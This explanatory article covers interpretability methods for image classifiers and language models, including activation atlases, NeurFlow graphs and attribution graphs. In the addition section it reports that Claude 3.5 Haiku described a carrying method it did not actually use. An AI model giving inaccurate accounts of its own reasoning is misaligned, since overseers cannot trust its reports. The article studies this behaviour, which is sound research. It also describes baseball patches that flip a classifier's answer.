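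A picture of a group may also fail to represent the whole group, because v·h(x) can be large when only some of its units are active. Suppose v = (1, 1). An image with activations (10, 0) scores 10 and one with activations (4, 4) scores only 8, although the second matches the group's mix exactly. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the score by a power of the cosine of the angle between h(x) and v. With a power of 1, the scores become 7.1 and 8, so optimisation favours the balanced image.

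### Patches, heatmaps and several facets

One can also collect the real image patches that activate a group most, instead of synthesising an image by optimisation. Real patches are certain to be realistic, but Erhan and colleagues point out that someone has to decide how many to keep, work out what they have in common, and guess which part of each patch mattered. If every patch with a floppy ear also contains fur, the collection doesn't show which of the two activates the group. Optimisation can separate them, because its objective favours fur only if fur raises the activation. However, real patches can cover the whole range from weak to strong activation, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme.

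A heatmap, such as a column of S enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows where a group is active but not which property of that place it responds to. Heatmaps from deep layers are also coarse. When Collins and colleagues factorised photographs of elephants into a single group, its map and the elephants' outlines overlapped by 65% (the area they shared divided by the area they covered together). Sharpening the map with a separate image-processing step raised this to 76%, so a crisp outline may come partly from the processing.

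A single synthetic image can also fail to show the variety of inputs a unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues started the optimisation from nine random images per unit and, to their surprise, usually got roughly the same pattern. They took this to mean that a unit's response has one main peak, at least in their small networks. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that well-chosen starting images can lead to very different pictures.

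For each class of photographs, Nguyen and colleagues took the roughly 1,300 training images and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer of a network much like AlexNet. They reduced each image's activations to a point on a plane, sorted the points into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. Each average was the starting point for an image made to strongly activate the class's output unit. For "grocery store", the resulting images showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network labelled two of these images most confidently as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" only second, so an image that strongly activates a unit does not always get that unit's label. The number of facets found also depends on the researchers' choice of ten clusters.

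*Feature Visualization* uses a simpler method, which optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. When a single image was optimised for one unit in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, it showed eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Real images, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, supported this reading. Rewarding variety can introduce unrelated details.

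### A photograph of a dog and a cat

A notebook published with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat, with six groups in layer mixed4d. It estimates each group's attribution to two of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes:

attribution of group i = Σ S_pi × C_ic × ∂y/∂A_pc

The sum is over all positions p and channels c, and y is the class's score before softmax. Since only differences between scores affect the probabilities, the last column gives the first attribution minus the second.

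| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.1 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.7 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.9 |

The notebook numbers the groups from left to right, according to where in the photograph each is most active.

Groups 1 and 2 favour the Labrador. In this photograph, strengthening either slightly would raise the Labrador score and lower the cat score a little. If the estimate were exact, group 1 alone would multiply the odds of Labrador over tiger cat by about 70. One needs the maps and the drawn images to tell whether the groups respond to an ear, a snout or the dog's colour. The two groups have nearly equal attributions, but they may respond to different things, and one may not be able to replace the other.

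Group 3 counts against both classes, but more against the cat, so it slightly favours the Labrador in a comparison of the two. It may support another class, but the notebook computed attributions only for these two.

Group 4 raises both scores almost equally, so it does little to distinguish the two animals, but it might help separate both from classes such as "sofa". A group that responds to animal fur would have this effect, but so would groups that respond to many other features.

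Groups 5 and 6 both favour the cat over the Labrador. About 70% of group 5's estimated effect comes from raising the cat score, while a similar share of group 6's comes from lowering the Labrador score. Describing group 6 as "evidence for a cat" would therefore leave out most of its estimated effect.

The six attributions add up to 4.4 for the Labrador and −0.2 for the cat. These totals differ from the class scores because they leave out the biases in later layers and whatever part of A the six groups did not reproduce.

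The attributions also do not show what would happen if someone removed a group. They are only first-order estimates, because several nonlinear layers separate mixed4d from the scores. Suppose two groups have strengths a = 2 and b = 2, and a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 3), which is 1. The gradient is 1 for each group, so each has an attribution of 2. Removing either group lowers the output by only 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. Measuring the effect of removing group 1 from the dog-and-cat example would require removing it and running the rest of the network.

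*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises this doubt itself. It calls the problem path dependence, meaning that the credit each part receives can depend on the order in which one adds the parts. In the small example, adding a first gives b all the credit, and adding b first gives it all to a. The article relies on experience, not measurement, in judging that path dependence is not the dominant concern for high-level features. It also calls many attribution methods unreliable and treats its own as a stand-in for better ones.

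The article's other main doubt is whether the pictures are reliable, since the method assumes that a unit means roughly the same thing in every image and that activation maximisation shows that meaning accurately. Many GoogLeNet units passed checks such as looking at real images that activate a unit to different degrees, but others were polysemantic. The article argues that a detector can be useful to think about even if it is flawed. It holds the display as a whole to a stricter standard, that it should not lead users to false conclusions about the model, and admits that its own displays could do better. It also warns against training a model to look right in such a display, because the model might learn to produce misleading pictures.

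### Choices that shape the groups

The researcher chooses the number of groups, and changing it changes what the groups appear to represent. Collins and colleagues factorised photographs of a gymnast using the deepest convolutional layer of the VGG-19 network. With one group, the group covered most of her body. With two, the groups separated her midsection from her limbs. Adding a third separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam. When they factorised photographs of motorbikes into three groups, two matched the label "wheel", one covering the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. With four groups, one picked out people, who appear in 60% of the motorbike pictures.

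Three to five groups gave the best match to parts that people had labelled. This result depends partly on the labels, because a group that correctly separated the ankle from the thigh would score badly if the labels only had "leg". The result also varied somewhat with the random starting values of the factorisation.

Another choice is which table to factorise. Activations describe what the layer responds to in the photograph, gradients describe what would change the output, and attributions estimate what produced the current output. Consider three units:

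| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Factorising activations would give unit A the most weight, although small changes in it do nothing to the score. Factorising gradients would emphasise B, which is silent in this photograph. Factorising attributions would leave only C. The dog-and-cat example factorised activations and computed the attributions afterwards, so its groups were not chosen to separate dog evidence from cat evidence. A single group could contain some of each, and the two would partly cancel in its attribution. (Gradients and attributions can also be negative, so plain NMF would need some adaptation.)

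*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for each photograph and says that reusing them on another would not work well. This lets six groups fit each photograph as closely as possible, but group 1 in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, so a finding about it does not carry over. Collins and colleagues avoid this by stacking the rows of A from many photographs and factorising them together. *CRAFT* (2022) factorises the activations of random crops to build a fixed set of directions, then computes only how strongly each direction is present in a new image.

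Collins and colleagues also found coherent groups for the parts of the Taj Mahal and for pyramids, although the network had no class for either. A coherent group on a recognisable object therefore does not necessarily contribute to the network's prediction of any label.

A factorisation can also fit the activations closely but lose information that the network relies on. Suppose a classifier answers "train" if −h₁ + h₂ + 10h₃ is positive and "bus" otherwise. The activations (5, 4, 0.2) give 1, so it answers "train". If a factorisation reproduces them as (5, 4, 0), the squared error, which is the usual measure of fit, is only 0.04, but the sum becomes −1 and the answer changes to "bus".

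In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found such failures in a real classifier, ResNet-34. They took images that it classified correctly, replaced the activations of its second-to-last layer with versions rebuilt from 25 groups, and let the final layer classify the result. With CRAFT's groups, accuracy on trains fell from 100% to 40%. Their method, also called FACE, penalises changes in the predicted probabilities as well as errors in the activations, and it kept accuracy at 100% in all the classes they compared. On ImageNet photographs, FACE changed the predictions least (0.220), despite having the largest error in the activations (0.497). The largest change in predictions, 0.359, came from ICE, an earlier NMF method that had the smallest error in the activations, 0.296.

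FACE was bound to do well on the change in predictions because it optimises that quantity directly. A better test is to remove the groups that each method ranks as most important and measure how quickly accuracy falls. FACE scored 0.891 on this test and CRAFT 0.752, where higher means a faster fall. Increasing the number of groups from 5 to 25 gave large gains, but adding more helped little. These results cover only the step from the last hidden layer to the label, not how the network computed that layer. The methods also ranked different features first for the same classifier. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's groups easier to understand.

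### Activation atlases

Carter and colleagues built an overview of what a layer of GoogLeNet can represent, which groups computed from one photograph cannot give. They call it an activation atlas. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They then used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the million lists of activations on a plane, with similar ones close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and used activation maximisation to draw an image of each average. They also averaged the attributions in each cell to label it with the class it most supports.

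In the middle layer mixed4c, animal heads blend into fur, then into legs and feet, and then into the ground beneath them. An atlas restricted to the class "fireboat" shows three main clusters in the next layer, mixed4d: windows, cranes and water. The windows cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". An atlas shows which activations occur and their average estimated effect, but not how later layers combine them, so it does not establish whether the network adds windows, a crane and water to get a fireboat.

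Averaging can also create activations that no photograph produced. If half the photographs in a cell have activations (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the atlas draws an image for the average, (0.5, 0.5). Cell size and UMAP settings also affect the result. Carter and colleagues tried ordinary clustering, whose centres lie close to real activations by design, but dropped it because the pictures were subjectively worse and harder to interpret. Choosing a display this way is reasonable, but it selects for readability rather than accuracy.

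The atlas led to predictions that the researchers could test. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball, and its attribution was strongest for "baseball". They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". They also tried ten such patches from different comparisons, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs, and in about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with random noise to check that it didn't work just by covering part of the original object.

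These tests change the input and observe the network's answer, so they give evidence about what affects the answer as well as what the units respond to, but only in selected cases. Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison of classes reveals such a patch, that some pictured features have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one network.

Rauber and colleagues made a similar prediction from a plot of activations. Their networks read house numbers from photographs, and each digit formed two clusters in the plot. The images showed that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds. They reasoned that the networks would do better without this distinction, so they converted the photographs to outlines and trained again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points in a fully connected network and by 0.65 in a convolutional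 one. These gains support their reading of the clusters, although outlines also remove colour and shading, which may have helped for other reasons.

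## Groups drawn as a graph in image classifiers

The dog-and-cat display showed estimates of how much each of six groups in one layer contributed to a label, but not which earlier groups those six depended on. A graph adds these connections by drawing groups of units as nodes, arranged by layer, with edges linking groups in successive layers. A path might run from fur to a dog's face to the label "Maltese dog". This looks much more like a line of reasoning than a single picture does, but whether it is one depends on what the edges represent.

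Suppose unit A responds to dog faces, unit B responds to dog tails, and unit C in the next layer computes ReLU(A). Photographs of whole dogs activate all three, so B and C co-occur, but setting B to zero would leave C unchanged. If a unit D responds to cat faces and C instead computes ReLU(A − 2D), C and D are rarely active together, yet D has a strong effect on C. A graph of co-occurrence would link C to B but not to D, and a graph of influence would do the opposite.

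### NeuroCartography

Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, present an interactive system for InceptionV1 that shows co-occurrence and influence in separate displays. It begins by grouping units in the same layer that detect the same thing. For each unit it finds the 200 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, and it puts units that share many of these photographs into a preliminary group. Units for cars and units for roads could end up together at this stage, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The system then compares where in a photograph the units are active:

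overlap of i and j = positions where both are active / positions where at least one is active

If unit i is active at 8 positions, unit j at 10, and both at 7, their overlap is 7/11, or 0.64. Units for cars and roads overlap little and end up in different groups, as do curve detectors for different orientations.

Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so the system uses a hashing method that finds strongly overlapping pairs with high probability. With Park and colleagues' settings, two units with an overlap of 0.8 on a photograph have about an even chance of matching, and two with an overlap of 0.5 have almost none. But the system joins two units if they match on just one of up to 100 sampled photographs, even if they are active in different places on the others.

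To show co-occurrence, the system places all units from all layers on a plane. It draws together units that respond most strongly to the same photographs and pushes randomly chosen units apart. Units for dog faces and furry bodies land near each other. Units for watermarks form a small cluster far from the rest, because a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything. Neighbouring units tend to respond to the same photographs, but this is not evidence that one feeds into the other.

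The edges are in a separate graph and follow a method from *Summit* (2019), an earlier system that drew a whole network as a graph of channels. For a chosen class, one unit's influence on another is the number of that class's photographs in which their connection is a major path for strong activation. To identify these paths, the system multiplies the first unit's activation map by the weights between the two units and takes the largest value. The edge between two groups is the average influence over all pairs of their units. This method estimates influence from the forward signal, without intervening on the network. It also favours excitation, because a connection with only negative weights cannot produce a large value, so the graph would probably miss an effect like that of D on C.

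Users can also set every position in a group's activation maps to 1, without any input photograph, and see which later groups become active. Starting from a group for dog faces, Park and colleagues reached groups for furry dog faces and for particular breeds. This method changes activations inside the network, but no ordinary photograph would activate only the dog-face group, and at every position. The test shows which later groups the connections can activate, and these may differ from the ones they activate when the network classifies a photograph of a Maltese dog.

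Park and colleagues tested whether people find the groups coherent. They showed 244 online workers sets of example patches from six units and asked which of them, if any, belonged together. In most sets, five units came from one group and the sixth was a random intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder in 11.8% of cases for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups the researchers picked by hand. When all six units were random, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%, so people readily see patterns where there are none. The study supports the coherence of the groups, which are the graph's nodes, but did not test the edges between them.

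### How NeurFlow builds its graph

NeuroCartography cannot split a polysemantic unit, so the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts has to go into a group as a whole. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide up what each unit responds to before grouping the units. They describe their method as the first to explain a network with groups of units as the basic elements, although NeuroCartography had already linked groups in a graph in 2021.

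NeurFlow builds one graph per class, working backwards from the class's output unit. It takes photographs that the network assigns to the class and crops them at full, half and quarter size, which gives roughly 2,500 patches. The "concept" of a unit a, written V_a, is the set of the k patches that activate it most. Cao and colleagues use k = 50.

The next step is to find the units in the preceding layer that matter most to a. Let V_a^S be the unit's top patches after removing a set of units S from that layer. The core units of a are the set whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in place:

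S_a = the set S of at most τ units that minimises |V_a^S ∩ V_a|

The vertical bars count the patches the two sets share, and τ is a cap, normally 16. If removing one set of 16 units leaves 5 of the original 50 patches among the top 50, and removing another leaves 40, the first set is closer to the core. Testing every set is impossible, because there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 512.

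Cao and colleagues therefore score each unit s separately, using integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017:

T(a, s, V_a) = Σ over patches in V_a, Σ over positions, of x × (1/N) Σₙ ∂y(nx/N)/∂x

Here x is the activation of s at one position, y is the activation of a at one position, and n runs from 1 to N = 50. The method raises x from near zero to its actual value in N steps and averages the gradients along the way, rather than taking the gradient only at the actual value. For example, let y = ReLU(x − 3) with x = 5, so that y = 2. Activation times gradient gives 5, which is more than the whole output. Along the path from 0 to 5, the gradient is 0 for the first three fifths and 1 for the rest, so it averages 0.4. The score is therefore 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is the amount y would fall if x were set to zero.

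NeurFlow selects the τ units with the largest absolute scores as the core units of a, so they can include strongly inhibiting units. It then repeats the procedure for each core unit, one layer further down.

Next, it divides each unit's 50 patches into "semantic groups". It describes each patch by the average activation of each channel in the preceding layer, then clusters the patches by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the best Silhouette score, which measures how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts should end up with at least one semantic group for each.

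Each core unit gets a separate edge to each semantic group of its parent. The weight of the edge from s to the j-th semantic group V_a,j is

w(a, s, V_a,j) = T(a, s, V_a,j) / Σ over s′ in S_a of |T(a, s′, V_a,j)|

Suppose a has three core units and two semantic groups, with these scores:

| Core unit | Score on ear patches | Weight | Score on wheel patches | Weight | Score on all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
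| s₁ | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| s₂ | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| s₃ | −1 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3 |

On all patches together, s₂ and s₃ have the same score. The separate edges show that s₂ contributes only to the response to ears, while s₃ mainly drives the response to wheels and slightly suppresses the response to ears.

NeurFlow groups the core units by clustering their semantic groups, each represented by the average activations of its patches. It joins two units if a semantic group of one shares a cluster with a semantic group of the other, and pictures the resulting group with the patches from the semantic groups in that cluster. A polysemantic unit can therefore appear in several nodes, with different patches in each.

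Finally, the weight of the edge from a group G_i to a group G_j in the next layer is the sum over all pairs of their units:

W(G_i, G_j) = Σ w(a, s, V_a,G_j), for every s in G_i and every a in G_j

V_a,G_j is the semantic group that places unit a in G_j. If the four weights between two pairs of units are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the edge between the groups has a weight of 1.0, their sum. NeuroCartography would average the same four weights to 0.25. Cao and colleagues chose the sum so that a group with a larger total score would count for more, whatever its size. However, the sum can hide strong connections, because weights of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to an edge of zero.

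### Tests on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet

Cao and colleagues tested the core units and the edge weights on two classifiers, using photographs from ImageNet. Their main measure is the share of a unit's top patches that remain after removing a set S, |V_a^S ∩ V_a| / |V_a|, where a low value means that S matters to that unit.

They first compared core units with random sets. For caps of 10, 30 and 50, they picked 50 target units from ten classes and drew 100 random sets of equal size for each, giving 15,000 comparisons per layer in each network. On average, removing the core units replaced more patches than removing a random set in every layer they tested, and the few random sets that did better did so by negligible margins. This test is too easy to establish their conclusion that the core units are near-optimal. If only a few dozen units in a layer influence the target, most random sets will contain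 hardly any of them, and 100 draws from 10³⁰ possible sets are too few to learn much about the best one.

Choosing the units with the largest weights on the target is an older, simpler method and a stronger baseline. Compared with this baseline, integrated gradients lowered the surviving share by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet across 100 target units. With 50 patches per unit, this means about four more replaced patches in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. The main advantage of integrated gradients may be that it also works between non-adjacent layers, where no single weight connects two units.

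Cao and colleagues tested how the core units affect the network's answers, using 50 random classes and caps of 4, 8 and 16. They removed either the core units (masking) or everything else in the layer (retaining), then did the same with equal numbers of random units for comparison. Masking core units consistently lowered accuracy more than masking random ones. The largest difference was in GoogLeNet's layer 5a, where masking core units brought accuracy to nearly zero and masking random units had minimal effect. Retaining core units preserved accuracy much better than retaining random ones. Because the cap applies to each target unit, a cap of 16 allows at most 16 core units just below the output but as many as 256 one layer further down.

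With caps of 4 and 8, the results of retaining only the selected units varied between the networks, and raising the cap from 20 to 24 made little difference. The researchers also enlarged the sets by half, adding the units that another method, NeuronMCT, ranked as most important. This hardly changed accuracy in ResNet50, which they take as evidence that the core sets are complete. But in GoogLeNet, the extra units improved accuracy by 25% when the researchers retained only the selected units in layer 5b, so 16 units were not enough for that layer. Retaining can also give misleading results if all the test images belong to one class, because a network reduced to the units that support that class may do well by giving the same answer for every image.

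Nobody knows the correct values of the edge weights, so they need a different test. Cao and colleagues took ten target units from ten classes, removed 500 random combinations of between 1 and 50 units, and correlated the change in the target's top patches with the sum of the absolute scores of the removed units. For single units, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50, but it fell as the sets grew. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, 0.6 means that the scores account for about 36% of the variation, so in the weakest layers an edge is a rough guide to the effect of removing one unit. Adding up scores ignores the possibility that two units can replace each other, which may partly explain the decline for larger sets. Of the other attribution methods they tried, only Gradient SHAP did about as well, and it was slower.

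All the tests of patches measure which patches the target unit responds to most, not how strongly it responds. If removing another unit halves the target's activation on every patch, the top 50 patches stay the same, so the measure doesn't change, though the effect on the next layer could be large. Conversely, if many patches activate the target almost equally, a tiny disturbance can replace much of the top 50.

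### Petals, leaves and bees

Cao and colleagues use the graph to explain mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whom they cite, had captioned photographs that ResNet50 labelled "bee", looked for frequent keywords in the captions, and concluded that flower petals bias the network towards this label. Because bees sit on flowers, the frequency of petals in these photographs shows only a correlation with the label.

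In the graph for "bee", one of ResNet50's last layers (layer4.2) has three groups. Their patches show pink petals, green background and bees. The researchers chose this layer because it has few groups, and they report consistent results in other layers and for other classes. To measure how strongly a group responds to part of a photograph, they divided each unit's activation by its highest activation on any patch and took the geometric mean:

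M = exp(average of log(activation / highest activation))

A single unit with a low relative activation lowers this score, M, a lot. If four units have relative activations of 0.8 and a fifth has 0.01, M is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.64. Only the five units closest to the group's centre were used, to limit the influence of outliers.

Most of the photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" scored highly for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues masked all the units in these groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the answer was no longer "bee". Masking random units made a negligible difference. This shows that the wrong answers depended on these particular units, which the evidence from captions had not shown. The captions had not revealed the green background either.

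To test whether the units stand for petals and leaves, the researchers masked each group and looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most, among the validation photographs of bees and the cropped patches. These images contained the matching feature, so masking a group identified the same feature as examining its activations. The result also suggests that the groups contribute to the score of real bees on flowers, as well as to mistakes. One would need to know how many real bees the masked network still recognises before treating the groups as a defect to remove.

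A further experiment compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT, an earlier method for finding critical units, on three classes. Masking NeuCEPT's two top groups had no effect on the predicted probabilities for the bald eagle and great white shark examples, while masking NeurFlow's changed them substantially, even though fewer units were masked. For "bee", masking either method's groups changed the answer.

### Where the graph can mislead

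All the patches in a graph come from photographs that the network assigns to one class. A unit may respond most to pink petals in the graph for "bee", but the same unit might respond most to pink feathers in the graph for "flamingo". The label "petals" would then fit the bee photographs but be too narrow for the unit as a whole. The scores are sums over the patches that excite each unit most, so the graph describes the class in general and may not match what happened in any one photograph. Graphs for language models usually cover a single prompt instead. Cao and colleagues name the reliance on top patches as a limitation, since other researchers also study weaker activations.

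The cap on core units can make a widely spread computation look concentrated. Suppose 400 units contribute equally to a target. The 16 core units account for 4% of the total, but NeurFlow divides each score by the sum over the core units only, so the absolute values of the 16 weights add up to 1. The edges would look the same if the other 384 units contributed nothing. This normalisation also removes differences between parents, because the edges into a unit that barely affects the label are as thick as the edges into one that decides it.

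NeurFlow joins two units if they share even one semantic group, so a unit can belong to several groups. Suppose unit A responds to ears and wheels, B to ears, and C to wheels. A then belongs to the ear group with B and to the wheel group with C. Each group's picture shows only one feature, but masking the ear group removes all of A, including its response to wheels. If the label changes, the lost response to wheels may be the cause. NeurFlow's division of patches is also not always reliable, because it always produces at least two semantic groups. If a unit responds to only one thing, its patches are still split arbitrarily, and the later clustering may or may not undo the split.

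Cao and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, label the groups and describe how groups in one layer form those in the next. For "great white shark", they judged that it identified the common features correctly. But GPT-4o saw only the patches, not the weights or the results of masking. It was also told that the lower-level features "combine to form the higher level feature" and asked to match them, though it could answer that there was no match. If patches of grey skin and patches of triangles precede patches of fins, GPT-4o can plausibly explain how skin and triangles make a fin, whether or not the network combines them that way. Its captions describe resemblances between pictures, so evidence that the groups are connected has to come from the edge weights and the masking tests.

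## Graphs of grouped features in language models

The best-known graphs for language models, unlike NeurFlow's, trace how the model arrived at a particular next token for one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic presented these attribution graphs in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

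Many of a language model's units are polysemantic, so the nodes of these graphs are learned features instead of units. The features belong to a second network trained to imitate part of the model. A graph therefore directly describes the second network, and it describes the model only to the extent that the two work alike.

### Replacing the units with learned features

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer read from this list and add to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the units, process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues left the attention layers unchanged and trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers.

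Each learned feature in the transcoder reads the residual stream x at one layer and computes

a = JumpReLU(w·x)

where w is the feature's list of weights and JumpReLU passes on w·x if it exceeds a threshold and gives zero otherwise. The feature then adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by a, to the imitated output of that layer's MLP, with a separate vector for each later MLP. Training penalises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, and also penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

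A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so matching the original was harder than it would be on ordinary text. Small errors in early layers also accumulate in later ones.

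To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors by running the original model, recording the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's output, and adding the differences back as constants. For example, if the MLP output is (1.2, 0.3) and the transcoder gives (1.0, 0.4), the constant is (0.2, −0.1). They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected version is constructed to give exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

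### From features to a graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the constants that repair the errors (error nodes) and the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the sum over every direct route from s to t, along the residual stream or through attention. With attention fixed, these routes are linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input.

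Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.8 from an error node. These add up to its full input of 4.3, but the feature's threshold makes its response nonlinear. If the threshold is 2, removing "Dallas" leaves an input of 1.3, which switches the "Texas" feature off, so its activation falls by 4.3 rather than by the 3 on the edge. The graph doesn't show where the error node's 0.8 came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

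Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. It then scores each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along each path from the node to the output and adding up the products. If feature P supplies 60% of the output's input and the word "Dallas" supplies half of P's, that path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the influence of "Dallas".

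By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They also measure completeness, which is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

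A graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so a researcher groups them by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. They are grouped into one node because only the word's initial D matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers group features by what activates them, what they promote, or their edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. One feature in a "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

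An edge between two groups adds up the contributions of all the source features and takes a weighted average over the target features. Adding a feature to the source group can therefore thicken the edge even though the model hasn't changed.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is unusually well suited to testing such a graph, because researchers can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for particular final digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. Each plot shows a feature's complete response to these sums. Examples from ordinary text had been less reliable, because the researchers had used them alone to label one feature "the sum ends in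 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

The graph for 36 + 59 has three main paths. Two estimate the size of the sum, with different precision, and the third works out its last digit:

| Path | Input features | Intermediate feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | near 36, near 60 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 + 9 | ends in 5 |

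The table merges the two size paths. Together, the results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away.

The intermediate features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having them. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes p(a) + q(b). Because

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

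a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. It needs features for particular pairs first.

The evidence so far is about the replacement model. To test the real model, the researchers set each group's features to the negative of their original values and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. Suppressing the features for either number's final digit also suppressed later features on the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's rough size did the reverse. This supports the claim that the two kinds of path are largely separate in the real model as well as in the graph.

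The graph was a better guide to which parts of the answer would change than to what they would change to. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, which ends in the same digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence for the feature's meaning than another sum would be, because the citation doesn't look like an addition problem.

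Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. But the graph for the 95 in that conversation had the same input, addition-table and sum features as the graph for the sum on its own. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

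The most telling evidence against the model's explanation is that the estimate of about 92 mostly survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so suppressing those features should have disturbed the estimate. The absence of a carrying step from the graph is weak evidence on its own, since the error nodes or the pruned parts could hide one. The answers 98 and 91 don't settle the question either, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1. The researchers ran these interventions on the bare sum, not on the conversation, but together with the matching graphs, the interventions make a good case that the explanation did not describe how the model did this sum.

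### How much the interventions can confirm

The interventions are not fully independent of the graph. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. With attention fixed, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment uses the same linear connections as the graph. A stronger test is whether C and the word's probability then change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

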